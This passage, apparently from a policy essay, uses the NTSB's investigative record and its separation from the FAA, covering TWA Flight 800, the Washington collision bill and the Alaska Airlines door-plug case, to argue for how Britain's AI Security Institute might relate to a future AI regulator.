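In July 1996 the centre fuel tank of TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded soon after the plane left New York, killing all 230 people on board. That December, long before it finished its investigation, the Board recommended that the FAA require changes to prevent explosive vapour from building up in fuel tanks. One option was to fill the empty space with nitrogen, which does not burn.

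The FAA first addressed things that might cause a spark. Advisory groups that included the industry thought nitrogen systems would cost too much for the number of lives they might save. In Bangkok in 2001, a fuel tank exploded on an airliner with no passengers aboard and killed a crew member. FAA engineers then developed a simpler and cheaper system, and the agency issued a rule in July 2008. Airlines had until the end of 2017, 21 years after the Board's recommendation, to finish modifying their existing aircraft.

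Part of this delay was reasonable. The Board can recommend whatever would prevent another accident, but a regulator has to consider what a rule will cost and whether the equipment works. The FAA also used the time to find a better design. But passengers remained at risk in the meantime, and the Board could not order even a temporary measure.

The Washington collision may lead to another long delay. The Board wants aircraft to carry equipment that receives position signals from nearby traffic and warns the crew. AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* reported that, in the Board's simulations, such warnings could have come up to 59 seconds before the impact. Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes* reported that the Senate passed a bill in December 2025 and the House passed a different one in April 2026. The Board said the House version fell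 short of its recommendations. In late July, a year and a half after the collision, the Board's chairwoman was still urging the two chambers to agree on a final text.

### Independence and its price

The Board was originally part of the Department of Transportation. Congress separated the two in 1974 because accidents may expose the department's own failures, and concluded that investigators had to be "totally separate and independent" from any other agency.

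The Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 accident supports that decision. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The NTSB found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that hold the plug in place. It also found that the FAA had contributed to the accident, because its inspections and audits had not made Boeing deal with repeated faults in how staff recorded the removal of parts. An FAA investigator would have found it much harder to write that about colleagues. If the Board made rules, it would have the same difficulty whenever one of them failed. Some people want to keep AISI separate from a future British regulator for a similar reason.

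Rules on budgets and testimony also protect the Board's independence. It must send its budget requests to Congress and the president at the same time, and no official can demand to approve its testimony first. CAISI has no comparable protection from the White House. Another rule keeps the Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so a company has less reason to fear what investigators will conclude. The Board still plays some part in enforcement, because pilots and mechanics can appeal to it when the FAA suspends their certificates. It received 284 such cases in 2025.

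The Board's lack of power is tolerable because another agency can act quickly. The day after the door plug blew out, the FAA grounded about 171 similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them. Alaska Airlines had already stopped flying its own, but the order covered other airlines too. The Board's final report came more than 17 months later. If Britain copied only the Board, nobody could keep a dangerous model off the market while AISI finished its report.

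A separate regulator also has to be willing to use its powers. In January 2026, *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) reported a journalism centre's finding that the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on only five of 81 recommendations from the Board. The Board cannot make the agency accept a recommendation, though it can repeat one, as it did in August 2025 after a machine reversing along a track killed a worker in Massachusetts.
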